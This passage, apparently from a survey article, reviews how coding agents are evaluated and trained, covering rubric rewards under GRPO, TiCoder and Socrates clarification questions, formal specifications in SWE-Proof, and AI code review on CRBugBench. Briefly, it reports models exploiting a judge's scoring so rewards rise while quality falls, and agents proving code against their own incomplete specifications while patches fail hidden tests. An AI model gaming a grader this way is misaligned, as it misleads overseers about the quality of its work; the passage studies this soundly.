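It would also help to know how human work scores. Lu and colleagues claim that maintainers would approve any patch that satisfies the criteria, but they give no results for ordinary human pull requests. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches in their sample. How far a model's 47% on FrontierCode falls short of human work depends on whether merged human patches would score, say, 60% or 95%.

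The accuracy claim is also unclear. Lu and colleagues first state that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives, or false acceptances, than SWE-Bench Pro. Later they state that it produces 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", which is a different claim because misclassifications would include false rejections. If a benchmark wrongly accepts 20 patches and wrongly rejects another 20, cutting the false acceptances by 81% leaves about 4, so the total errors fall from 40 to 24, or by 40%. Lu and colleagues base the figure on an analysis of agents' attempts but don't explain who decided which verdicts were wrong. The comparison is also out of date, because Dan and colleagues have since repaired or removed most of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks.

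### Why equal rewards teach a model nothing

Written criteria can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with others on the same task. In its simplest form, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Training makes similar attempts more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

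| Group of four attempts | Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail the tests | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Three pass | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 |
| All pass | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All pass, and the reward includes quality | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2, 0, 0, −0.2 |

When all four attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if one patch is much better than the others. This happens more often as models improve. When three of the four pass, training reinforces all three equally, whether they are tidy, clumsy or wrong.

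*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 300 randomly chosen patches that had passed their tests during training. Of these, 87 were incorrect, 97 were correct and 116 remained undetermined. Faulty tests also produce groups in which every attempt fails. In the original training data, every reward was zero in 20.7% of groups, and about two thirds of those groups were on tasks whose tests could reject valid solutions.

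Adding a quality score makes the advantages differ again, but it also makes small errors by the judge important. *PrismaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code for visual output, uses a common version of the formula:

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the four quality scores in the table, the best attempt gets about +1.41 and the worst −1.41. If the scores are 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 instead, the advantages are almost exactly the same. A judge's trivial preference between two equally good patches can therefore influence training as strongly as a real difference in quality.

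### Training on patches that already pass

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied written criteria to questions whose answers a program can't easily check. A model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes weighted criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. With code, tests can check part of the answer first. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Posterior-GRPO that rewards preferred qualities, such as elegance, only when the code runs successfully.

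*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) reports the clearest results for coding agents. A model grades a group of attempts together against five criteria, and the grades alter the advantages used in training. The researchers compared the trained agent with a baseline on 30 DeepSWE tasks. Claude Opus 5, which had not done the grading during training, ranked anonymous attempts presented in random order. The new method's average quality score was 4.03, compared with 3.70 for the baseline, and its passing patches won 69.8% of their comparisons on average. It did best on precision, keeping changes small and avoiding side effects. The separate judge and anonymous attempts were sensible precautions, but the judge applied the method's own five criteria, and 30 tasks is a small sample. The experiment shows that agents can learn to satisfy written criteria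 better, but it does not show that maintainers would merge more of their patches.

Other projects reward how an agent works as well as what it submits. *Orchard* (2026) bases 15% of its written-criteria reward on the patch and 85% on how well the agent checked it, including whether a wrong patch would fail the agent's tests. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a model write criteria for each issue, which can name the files and functions an agent should change. These criteria give the agent more guidance than a final pass or fail, but they could penalise a valid repair made elsewhere.

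In these systems, a model often writes the criteria, so they no longer reflect a maintainer's judgement. In *Agentic Rubrics*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore a codebase and write a checklist, which a second model used to score patches without running any tests. Patches that passed the official tests scored higher than patches that failed about 89% of the time. When the scores were used to choose among 16 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-30B at each task, the chosen patches solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified, at least 3.5 percentage points more than the other selection methods they tried. Performance dropped significantly when the agent wrote the checklist without exploring the codebase.

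A checklist can agree with the tests and still be wrong about qualities the tests don't measure. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) instructs the model that writes the criteria not to search the project's history for the human solution. This should keep incidental details of that solution out of the criteria, but the model then has to decide for itself what the description requires. Zhong and colleagues found that agents given a similar job often enforced details the requirement had left open.

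A model can also learn to exploit the judge's scoring during training. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, warned in September 2026 that a judge's scores can keep rising while the quality of the work declines. Its remedy, Rubric Dropout, is based on a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. It reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Orchard* reports that all its measures of good practice rose during training, but the same judge supplied both those measures and the reward, so the rise alone can't rule out that the model was exploiting the judge.

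Better tests remain useful even when quality counts towards the reward, because a wrong patch that passes may also be tidy and well documented. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* reports that nearly a third of the tasks in an audit of three public training sets accepted a wrong patch. A small model solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified after training on an unchanged set, and 65.0% after training on filtered and repaired tasks.

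## TiCoder asks users about inputs on which candidate programs differ

TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft, has a model write many programs for the same request, then asks the user only about cases in which those programs behave differently. FrontierCode's maintainers, by contrast, write down their standards before any agent submits a patch. TiCoder first appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version and experiments with it.

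### One answer tells a set from a list with repeats

Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder then goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes candidate programs and, separately, possible tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed result. In the larger experiments there were 100 candidates and 50 tests for each request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
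3. It picks a test that some candidates pass and others fail, and shows it to the user.
4. The user answers "yes" if the proposed result is right, "no" if it is wrong, or "undefined" if the function was never meant to handle that input.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. After "undefined", it discards none.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it runs out of useful tests or reaches a set number of questions. The user then gets the remaining candidates, ranked by how many tests they pass, and the approved tests.

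Lahiri, who also worked on TiCoder, gives two questions for this request:

| Lists | Proposed result | User's answer |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3] | Yes |
| [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] | [2, 2] | No |

Approving [2, 3] rules out some misreadings, such as returning everything in either list. It doesn't show whether the user wants to keep repeats, because neither list has any. Rejecting [2, 2] shows that the user wants a set, in which each element appears once, and TiCoder discards every candidate that returned the 2 twice.

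If the user had approved [2, 2], two possible programs would have remained. One returns every element of the first list that also occurs in the second, while the other pairs off matching elements. For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 3], the first program returns [2, 2] and the second returns [2]. TiCoder would have needed a third question to choose between them.

A "no" answer rules out one result but doesn't give the correct one. In a second version of TiCoder, the user therefore types the correct result, here [2], and TiCoder discards every candidate that returns anything else.

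### Choosing the next question

The idea comes from interactive program synthesis, a field in which a system searches for a program that fits a user's examples and asks for more information when several programs fit. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, studied how to choose the questions. They measure uncertainty as entropy. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the answer is

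H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

H is measured in bits, and a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely yields exactly one bit. Each candidate program implies a definite answer to each question, so asking a question reduces the uncertainty by H on average. The best next question is therefore the one whose answer is hardest to predict.

With eight equally likely candidates, the starting uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

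| How the question splits the eight | Information from the answer | Average uncertainty left | Most questions needed with splits of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four and four | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 |
| Seven and one | 0.54 bits | 2.46 bits | 7 |

Questions that split the candidates evenly reduce eight to four, then two, then one. Isolating one candidate per question may finish sooner, but it takes 4.4 questions on average and seven at worst. Tiwari and colleagues compare the even strategy to binary search, which finds a place in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Real questions rarely split the candidates so evenly, and planning the shortest series of questions is computationally hard in general. Their method picks the most informative question at each step, which does not always give the shortest series.

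TiCoder uses a simpler score, the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. An even split scores 1, a split of seven and one scores 1/7, and a test on which all candidates agree scores 0. The score ignores candidates that crash, which can waste a question. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of computing the proportion of zeros in a list. On an empty list, 8 of 80 candidates passed the proposed test, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. This test had the highest score, 8/11, but the reference solution also divides by zero on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and TiCoder could not discard anything.

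Both methods depend on how likely each reading is, but counting candidates measures how often the model generates a reading rather than how likely the user is to want it. Suppose that, for the remove-duplicates request, 90 candidates keep one copy of each number and 10 drop repeated numbers altogether. A question that separates the two groups yields only 0.47 bits, and TiCoder scores it 1/9. Both methods would rank a question about a minor detail higher if it split the candidates evenly, even if the user cared much more about the repeats.

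Earlier synthesis systems could often calculate an input on which candidate programs differ, because they worked in small, specialised languages. Fakhoury and colleagues consider this infeasible for a general language such as Python. TiCoder therefore relies on the model to suggest tests, and can miss differences that those tests don't reveal.

### Fifteen programmers judge AI-written code

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 people, each of whom completed three short Python tasks. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from zero. Each task came with four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one from the benchmark. Participants had up to 15 minutes to decide which program, if any, was correct. They could run the code but not edit it.

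Each participant used a different set-up for each task. In the control set-up, they saw all five programs at once. In the other two, they first answered two of TiCoder's questions, with yes or no in one set-up and by supplying the result in the other. If they answered correctly, they had only three or four programs left to compare.

| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | User supplies the result |
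|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported cognitive load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the mental effort that participants reported. The differences in time could have been due to chance.

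The study was small, with 15 people in each set-up, so the difference between 40% and 84% is six or seven people. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the original paper lists nine of the 15 as academics. The researchers made sure that a correct program was always present and that the questions would remove one or two faulty ones. Part of the improvement may have come from having fewer programs to read.

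The original benchmark description of one task was ambiguous about whether "aa_bb_cc" should count as lowercase words joined by an underscore. The study's version asked for exactly two words and a single underscore, so participants were checking programs against a clear requirement that someone else had written. Their results are therefore good evidence that TiCoder's questions help people find bugs, but weaker evidence that the questions help people clarify their own intentions.

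A larger experiment simulated the user by answering TiCoder's questions with the reference solutions to 591 benchmark problems, so every answer was correct. On one benchmark, the share of problems for which GPT-4-turbo's first choice was right rose from 69.8% to 80.7% after one yes-or-no question, and to 83.1% after five. The paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points when the simulated user supplies results, but the average in its table, which covers seven models and two benchmarks, is 33.5.

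In that experiment, Fakhoury and colleagues also put all of the benchmark's tests into GPT-4-32k's instructions, and the model's success rate reached 80.9%. With a single TiCoder question, it reached 81.6%. Running the candidates matters because a model can write code that fails a test it has been shown, and TiCoder discards any candidate that fails an approved test.

### Multiple-choice questions about behaviour

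Typing the right result for a single input can be tedious when the input is a large table or a crowded photograph. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) built Socrates, a system that describes a situation and offers a choice of behaviours. For example, it asks whether the program should return one row per user, one row per user and date, or one row per original record when a table has several rows for the same user.

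To write such a question, Socrates first works out the conditions under which each pair of candidate programs must give different results. It looks for a simple condition that separates as many pairs as possible, then groups the candidates by what they do under that condition. It merges these into at most four groups of similar size and, for each one, finds a short logical description that fits no other group. A language model then puts the question into English.

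Suppose three programs each add a column of sums to a table. The first does nothing else, the second also removes rows that start with a negative number, and the third also removes rows that start with zero. Socrates asks about a table whose first row starts with −1 and second row starts with 0. The user chooses among three outputs: one with both rows, one with only the row that starts with 0, and one with only the row that starts with −1. Any choice leaves exactly one program. A question with four equally likely answers yields 2 bits of information, twice as much as the best yes-or-no question.

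Barnaby and colleagues asked 18 computer science students to answer questions from Socrates and from earlier systems that ask for the correct output.

| Type of task | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, supplying the output |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Restructuring nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing photographs | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching photographs | 92.3% | 57.8% |
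| All tasks | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The overall difference is statistically significant, and the average times were similar. Guessing explains some of the difference, since someone guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time, while a guessed table will almost never be right. The study didn't include yes-or-no questions like TiCoder's, so it can't show which of the two formats is better.

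Errors accumulate when a task needs several questions. If each answer has an 88.5% chance of being correct and the answers are independent, a user gets three in a row right 69% of the time. With a 64.1% chance per answer, this drops to 26%. In a separate test with simulated answers that were always correct, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks, while three earlier systems each found it in 76% to 86% of the tasks they were tested on. The earlier systems failed mostly because they stopped asking once the remaining programs agreed on a fixed set of inputs, even when those programs differed on other inputs.

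Socrates can cover all inputs because the programs it handles are short and written in specialised languages, though it analyses loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. Its guarantee also assumes that the intended program is among the candidates and that the user answers correctly.

### When questions about inputs don't help

If all the candidates misread the request in the same way, no input separates them. For example, if every program written for the remove-duplicates request keeps one copy of each number, they all return the same result for the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], and TiCoder scores the test 0. In the simulation with GPT-4-turbo, 13% of the problems in the benchmark described above had no correct program among the 100 candidates, so even perfect answers couldn't have led to one.

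A test on which the candidates agree can still be useful if the user sees it. A user who rejects [1, 2, 3, 4] would eliminate every candidate, which would reveal that something is wrong. But TiCoder's score doesn't favor that test over one with no repeats, because both score 0.

Users can also give wrong answers. In the task about the smallest missing number, half of the participants who had to supply the result for [1, 2, 4, 6] typed 3, although the count starts from zero and the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result approved it. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have noticed that 3 was wrong if TiCoder had proposed it. They consider an option to skip a question essential, because one wrong answer discards every correct candidate. Users who are unsure can't use "undefined" to skip, because it means that the function need not handle the input.

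In a shared project, the person who made the request may have no view on which behavior is right. The user who couldn't save a Matplotlib figure wanted the error to go away and may never have considered whether a reloaded figure should be able to access its canvas, so that question has to go to a maintainer.

Larger programs are harder to ask about because their behaviour depends on more than one visible input. A question that exposed the faulty Django patch, which never repaired the flush method, would have to describe a sequence of writes and flushes. A question about code that uses a database might also have to describe the database's contents. Some differences that matter to maintainers don't affect behaviour. The two ways of printing a warning in FrontierCode's jsonschema task give identical output on every input, so TiCoder can't ask a question that distinguishes them.

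### An empty list can satisfy a specification

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning an informal request into something a machine can check. Approved tests take the least effort, but each one specifies what should happen for only one input. Assertions, which a program checks each time it runs, cover more cases. With more effort, a developer can write a logical specification and use a program called a verifier to prove that the code satisfies it for every permitted input.

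Such a proof removes the worry about untested inputs if the specification is right. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts all correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. Known examples offer a rough check on both. A sound specification should accept every correct pair of input and output. To measure completeness, one can replace the correct outputs with wrong ones and calculate the share that the specification rejects.

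Lahiri illustrates the problem with a specification that GPT-4 wrote for the shared-elements task. It is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

```
// Anything in the result is in both lists
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> x in a && x in b

// No element appears twice in the result
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] != result[j]
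```

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but an empty list satisfies it because it has no elements that could be missing from the inputs or appear twice. A program that always returns an empty list would therefore pass the verifier, with a valid proof for every possible input. An automatic completeness check found the fault. Replacing the one-way arrow `==>` in the first condition with `<==>` fixes it by also requiring every shared element to be in the result.

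The corrected specification still contains decisions that only the user can confirm. Its second condition forbids repeats, so it would reject the right program for someone who wanted [2, 2]. It also accepts the shared elements in any order, so both [2, 3] and [3, 2] are valid results for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. That is a fault only if the user needs them in order. A user who approves the specification has to settle the same question about repeats that TiCoder asked with two short lists, but has to find it in a line of logic first.

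### Claude Opus 4.8 proves its own specifications

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on real software. They used models with access to the reference patch and the hidden tests to build a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They measured how well Claude Opus 4.8 resolved the issues with different kinds of help. The ranges below cover three verifiers.

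| What the agent received besides the issue and the code | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and the prepared specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

A prepared specification helped the agent a lot, and only about a third of the gain came from revealing where to make the change. Writing its own specification didn't help the agent. For 498 of the 500 tasks in one run, it wrote a program that provably met its own specification, but 69 of the accompanying patches failed the hidden tests.

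To find out what was wrong with such specifications, Ma and colleagues gave the agent a separate task of writing only a specification and a program that satisfied it. Three AI judges then assessed each specification on five properties, and it passed if a majority approved all five. The judges could run programs through the verifier and test the agent's assumptions on the project's real code. On average, 56% of the specifications passed.

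| Property | Specifications that failed |
|---|---|
| Its assumptions about existing functions are true | 1.9% |
| It admits every input that the corrected code should handle | 3.1% |
| Correct code can satisfy it (soundness) | 13.1% |
| Faulty code cannot satisfy it (completeness) | 3.9% |
| It covers all the behaviour that the issue requires (faithfulness) | 42.5% |

The agent usually described each function correctly but left out part of what the issue required. Ma and colleagues assess soundness and completeness only for the functions that a specification describes, so a specification can be sound and complete even if it omits half the task.

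One example is the Django form that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The agent extended the existing error handling, so the form returned the submitted values as "1234567821345678-1-1". The agent's specification allowed either a valid date or a "fallback", and didn't describe the returned text. The verifier accepted the proof on the first attempt in 27 seconds, but the patch failed because the hidden test requires the text "0-0-0". When the agent specified the same task in a separate run, it again left out the text. All three judges rejected that specification as unfaithful, though they approved its other four properties.

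The judges were right that the specification allowed the form to return almost anything. But they knew the required text from the reference patch. Someone reviewing a specification for a new issue would have to decide what the form should return.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the judges' verdicts predict failure on hidden tests. A stronger model, which saw neither the patches nor their test results, assessed 2,000 specifications that the agent had written alongside its patches. Patches failed the hidden tests 2.1% of the time when their specifications passed and 22.3% of the time when they didn't. An audit like this could help a team decide which changes need closer attention, although this one rejected 58% of the specifications that came with successful patches. All the judges were models, so the study doesn't show whether a project's maintainers would have agreed.

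### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

A specification can be harder to review than the patch it describes. In another Django issue, objects kept their database identifier after deletion, and the fix is one added line that clears it. Ma and colleagues' specification for one verifier requires the program to clear the identifier only if the deletion succeeds, report the correct number of deleted rows, and send no more than one deletion command to the database. Their specifications for the other two verifiers cover only the cleared identifier and the count. All three specifications passed the same checks. To approve one of them, a reviewer would need to know whether an extra database command matters, and might well find the single line of Python easier to judge.

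Verifiers can help with some of this review. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for formally verified codebases, describes an error that survived manual review until GPT-5.5 proved that two specifications contradicted each other. *Vero* reports 38 cases in which a specification was false or impossible to satisfy, each checked by hand against the original source code. But a specification can be consistent and still describe the wrong behaviour, as with the reversed temperature alarm that Hall and Eiers inserted among the hemodialysis requirements.

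For the Django date form, answering a multiple-choice question would be much easier than working through a page of logic. If someone submits a year too large for Python to represent, should the form return the submitted values, or "0-0-0", which it will then reject as an invalid date? A maintainer could probably decide in seconds. However, TiCoder and Socrates can ask this only if at least one candidate program returns "0-0-0", and Claude Opus 4.8's code returned the submitted values in both runs that Ma and colleagues describe.

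## CRBugBench and the limits of human and AI reviewers

TiCoder and Socrates let people judge a program's behaviour without reading its code, but most projects still rely on a reviewer to read each change before they merge it. That reviewer is now often an AI agent. CRBugBench, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how many known bugs such agents find. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built it for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* to test whether AI could both write and review a company's code with little or no human supervision.

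### Bugs that people confirmed by fixing them

CRBugBench checks whether a review agent finds a bug that people later fixed. Earlier review benchmarks usually scored an agent on how well it matched human comments, but people sometimes comment on trivia, and an agent may make a good point that no person made.

CRBugBench's 1,000 open-source tasks come from 98 projects. In half of them, a reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before merging. In the other half, the reviewers missed the bug and someone reported it later. To find the pull request that introduced a missed bug, Yang and colleagues looked up which one had last changed the lines that the later fix altered. This method can wrongly identify a harmless tidy-up as the source of the bug, so they had a model check each link between a bug and a pull request. They inspected 40 of the collected bugs themselves and judged 37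 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

Another 800 tasks come from two private codebases at one large company, which the models can't have been trained on. These codebases average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in the open-source projects.

The agent receives the proposed change, its description and a copy of the project with all later history removed. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings, most serious first, and three judge models vote on whether any of them matches the known bug. On 40 reviews that the researchers also marked by hand, agreement between the judges and the researchers was almost perfect (kappa 0.89).

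### The best agent finds 72% of the known bugs

Claude Opus 5 did best of the ten models tested.

| Comments counted | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First one | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| First five | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| First ten | 86.0% | 68.6% |

It found 71.9% of the bugs overall within five comments. A review cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7%. The study's newest models date from July, and stronger ones have come out since.

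The agents' results fell by up to 25.5% on the company's code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To recognise the others, a reviewer had to check other files, run the code or know something about the project. The difference in visibility accounts for only a fifth of the drop, and the rest remains unexplained. Developers also find gaps in AI reviews. In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% found AI review comments incomplete at least half the time.

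Yang and colleagues also estimated how each feature of a task affected an agent's odds of finding a bug, holding the other features constant. The odds were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the changed lines. Agents did worse on large changes and on those that mixed code, tests and configuration. The odds were about half as high when the pull request was a bug fix, perhaps because the agent concentrated on whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it broke. Agents were also more likely to miss minor bugs and usability problems. The size of the codebase made no detectable difference.

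Agents often missed bugs in files they had opened. The six strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and only 8% of their actions ran code. In a task from the browser-automation tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

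### Bugs that nobody has found

CRBugBench includes only bugs that people have found, so an agent's score doesn't change if it finds or misses a bug that everyone else overlooked. The 71.9% is therefore a share of known bugs, and the share of all bugs could be quite different. Claude Opus 5 did worse on the bugs that reviewers had missed than on those they had caught, which suggests that bugs that are hard for people tend to be hard for agents too. If so, it would probably do even worse on bugs that no one has found yet.

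False alarms don't affect the score either. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and only one had to match the known bug. The others may have been valuable, trivial or wrong. In an industrial study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers closed 26.2% of an AI tool's comments without acting on them.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. The researchers took half the tasks from bugs that human reviewers had caught and half from bugs they had missed, so the 50% reflects that choice and isn't a measured detection rate. The 82.1% is that 50% plus the agent's 64.2% of the other half. This estimate assumes that reviewers who see an AI review would still find everything they found without one.

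### AI-written reviews change where people look

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that assumption. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review the code. The developers started some reviews from nothing, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review that identified every planted problem and that the researchers presented as AI-written. Each condition had 24 reviews.

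| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that drew a comment | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had found half of the remaining problems, matching the share they found when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. They reached only 50%, because they mostly focused on the lines GPT-4 had commented on.

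Their reviews listed more problems, but the additional ones were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two other developers gave GPT-4's extra findings an average of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems. One problem GPT-4 missed was a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. GPT-4's help didn't save time or make the developers more confident. Even the complete reviews saved no time, since people still had to check each comment against the code.

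GPT-4 is now an old model, and most of the planted problems were about maintainability, so the 50% is only a rough guide to how many bugs people find. The complete reviews show that a better tool leads to better results, because the developers kept nearly all of its correct comments. But in both AI conditions, what the developers found depended mainly on what the tool had found.

The evidence on whether AI helps reviewers save time is mixed. According to *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), an AI assistant cut the average review time by 23% in a company experiment with more than 200 engineers. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests in which the average time to close rose after a company introduced AI reviews. Neither result shows whether reviewers found more bugs.

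### Large changes get less attention per file

Human reviewers also miss bugs because they examine some parts of a change less carefully than others. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to about 60% for ten additional files. The paper also cites an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file shown than in the last.

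Files that drew more comments were no less likely to need a later bug fix. This doesn't show that the comments were useless, since complicated files attract both comments and bugs, but a team can't treat many comments as proof of a careful review. Files at the top of the list later appeared in a bug fix 56.7% of the time, modestly less often than files in 30th place (61.5%). Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later fixes. Very small ones may have done worse because a tiny change gives the reviewer too little context.

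Review time is also a poor measure of care. In the company experiment, reported in full in *DeputyDev* (2025), review time barely correlated with the number of changed lines (0.095 at most).

Some changes get no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents wrote most of the reviews on the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of those from accounts that use automation to submit pull requests in bulk.

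### Do reviewers trust AI too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study seem to have made errors of omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

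Diomidis Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that programmers who misunderstand a system soon find out when they write a change themselves, because it doesn't work. A reviewer who approves an agent's passing patch gets no such warning. Language models also tend to produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong.

Knowing that the author used AI may not affect reviewers' ratings much. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings of the code or its author, but they rated identical code slightly but significantly lower when the label gave the author a junior job title. Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, and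 earlier studies of people less used to it did find a penalty for AI use.

Butler and colleagues measured engineers' opinions of the code, not how many bugs they found. They noticed that some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs, and made one comment compulsory partway through the study. Direct evidence on automation bias in this setting is still scarce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of bias and fatigue among people reviewing AI-written pull requests as future work.

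### Requiring a script that shows the fault

A reviewer can check an AI's verdict more easily if the AI also supplies code to run. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* applied this idea to SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately labelled 1,854 patches that had passed their tests. The models saw the task description, relevant code and the patch, but not the tests or the human-written fix. For each patch they called incorrect, they had to supply a script that exposed the fault.

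The researchers ran each script on the original code, the human fix and the patch. They accepted a script as proof only if the original code and the human fix gave the same output and the patch gave a different one. This showed that the patch had changed behaviour that the human fix preserved. One patch for the data library pandas, for instance, passed every test but ignored a parameter called `into`.

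| Verdict on the 1,854 patches | Number |
|---|---|
| Claude called it incorrect | 705 |
| GPT called it incorrect | 1,088 |
| Both called it incorrect | 656 |
| Both did, and a script confirmed it | 484 |
| Both did, but no script confirmed it | 172 |

The two models' kappa was 0.50, lower than the 0.69 that Le and colleagues' developers averaged on other patches. Both models rejected the last 172 patches, but the researchers recorded them as undetermined. Many of these patches may well be wrong, because the rule can't confirm that a fix is incomplete. If a patch repairs only some of the cases in a bug report, the original code is also wrong on the remaining cases. The original code's output then differs from the human fix's output, so a script that tests those cases doesn't count.

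People can still disagree about a patch when a script meets the rule. Two of the researchers judged 15 of the confirmed patches without knowing the models' verdicts. One called 10 of them incorrect and the other called 12 incorrect. They may have overlooked some faults, or considered some of the changed behaviour acceptable. But anyone who disputes a verdict can run the script and argue about a specific result.

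### A failed test is better evidence than a passed one

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, call a disputed point "groundable" if an independent check can settle it. In their example from Django, a database filter was supposed to reject any value other than true or false. GPT-5.4 added the condition `not in (True, False)`, but the filter still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. A reader can easily miss this mistake, though a test using the number 1 reveals it immediately.

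To see whether a model could write such tests, Guo and colleagues had one generate a test for each patch and kept only the tests that failed on the unrepaired code. They then ran each remaining test on the patched code. The patch was wrong in 82% of the cases where the test still failed, but correct in only 30% of the cases where it passed.

Part of this contrast comes from the sample, because about 70% of the submissions that contained any code were wrong. A failed test therefore raised the chance that a patch was wrong from about 70% to 82%, while a passed test left the chance that it was correct unchanged at about 30%. The automatic checks decided only 36 of 121 cases, and about 15 of those were submissions with no code, so both percentages are based on roughly 20 cases. The direction of the contrast still makes sense, because a valid failing test identifies something the patch gets wrong,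 while a pass leaves every other input untested. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that AI-written tests detected at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written code, even with a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults.

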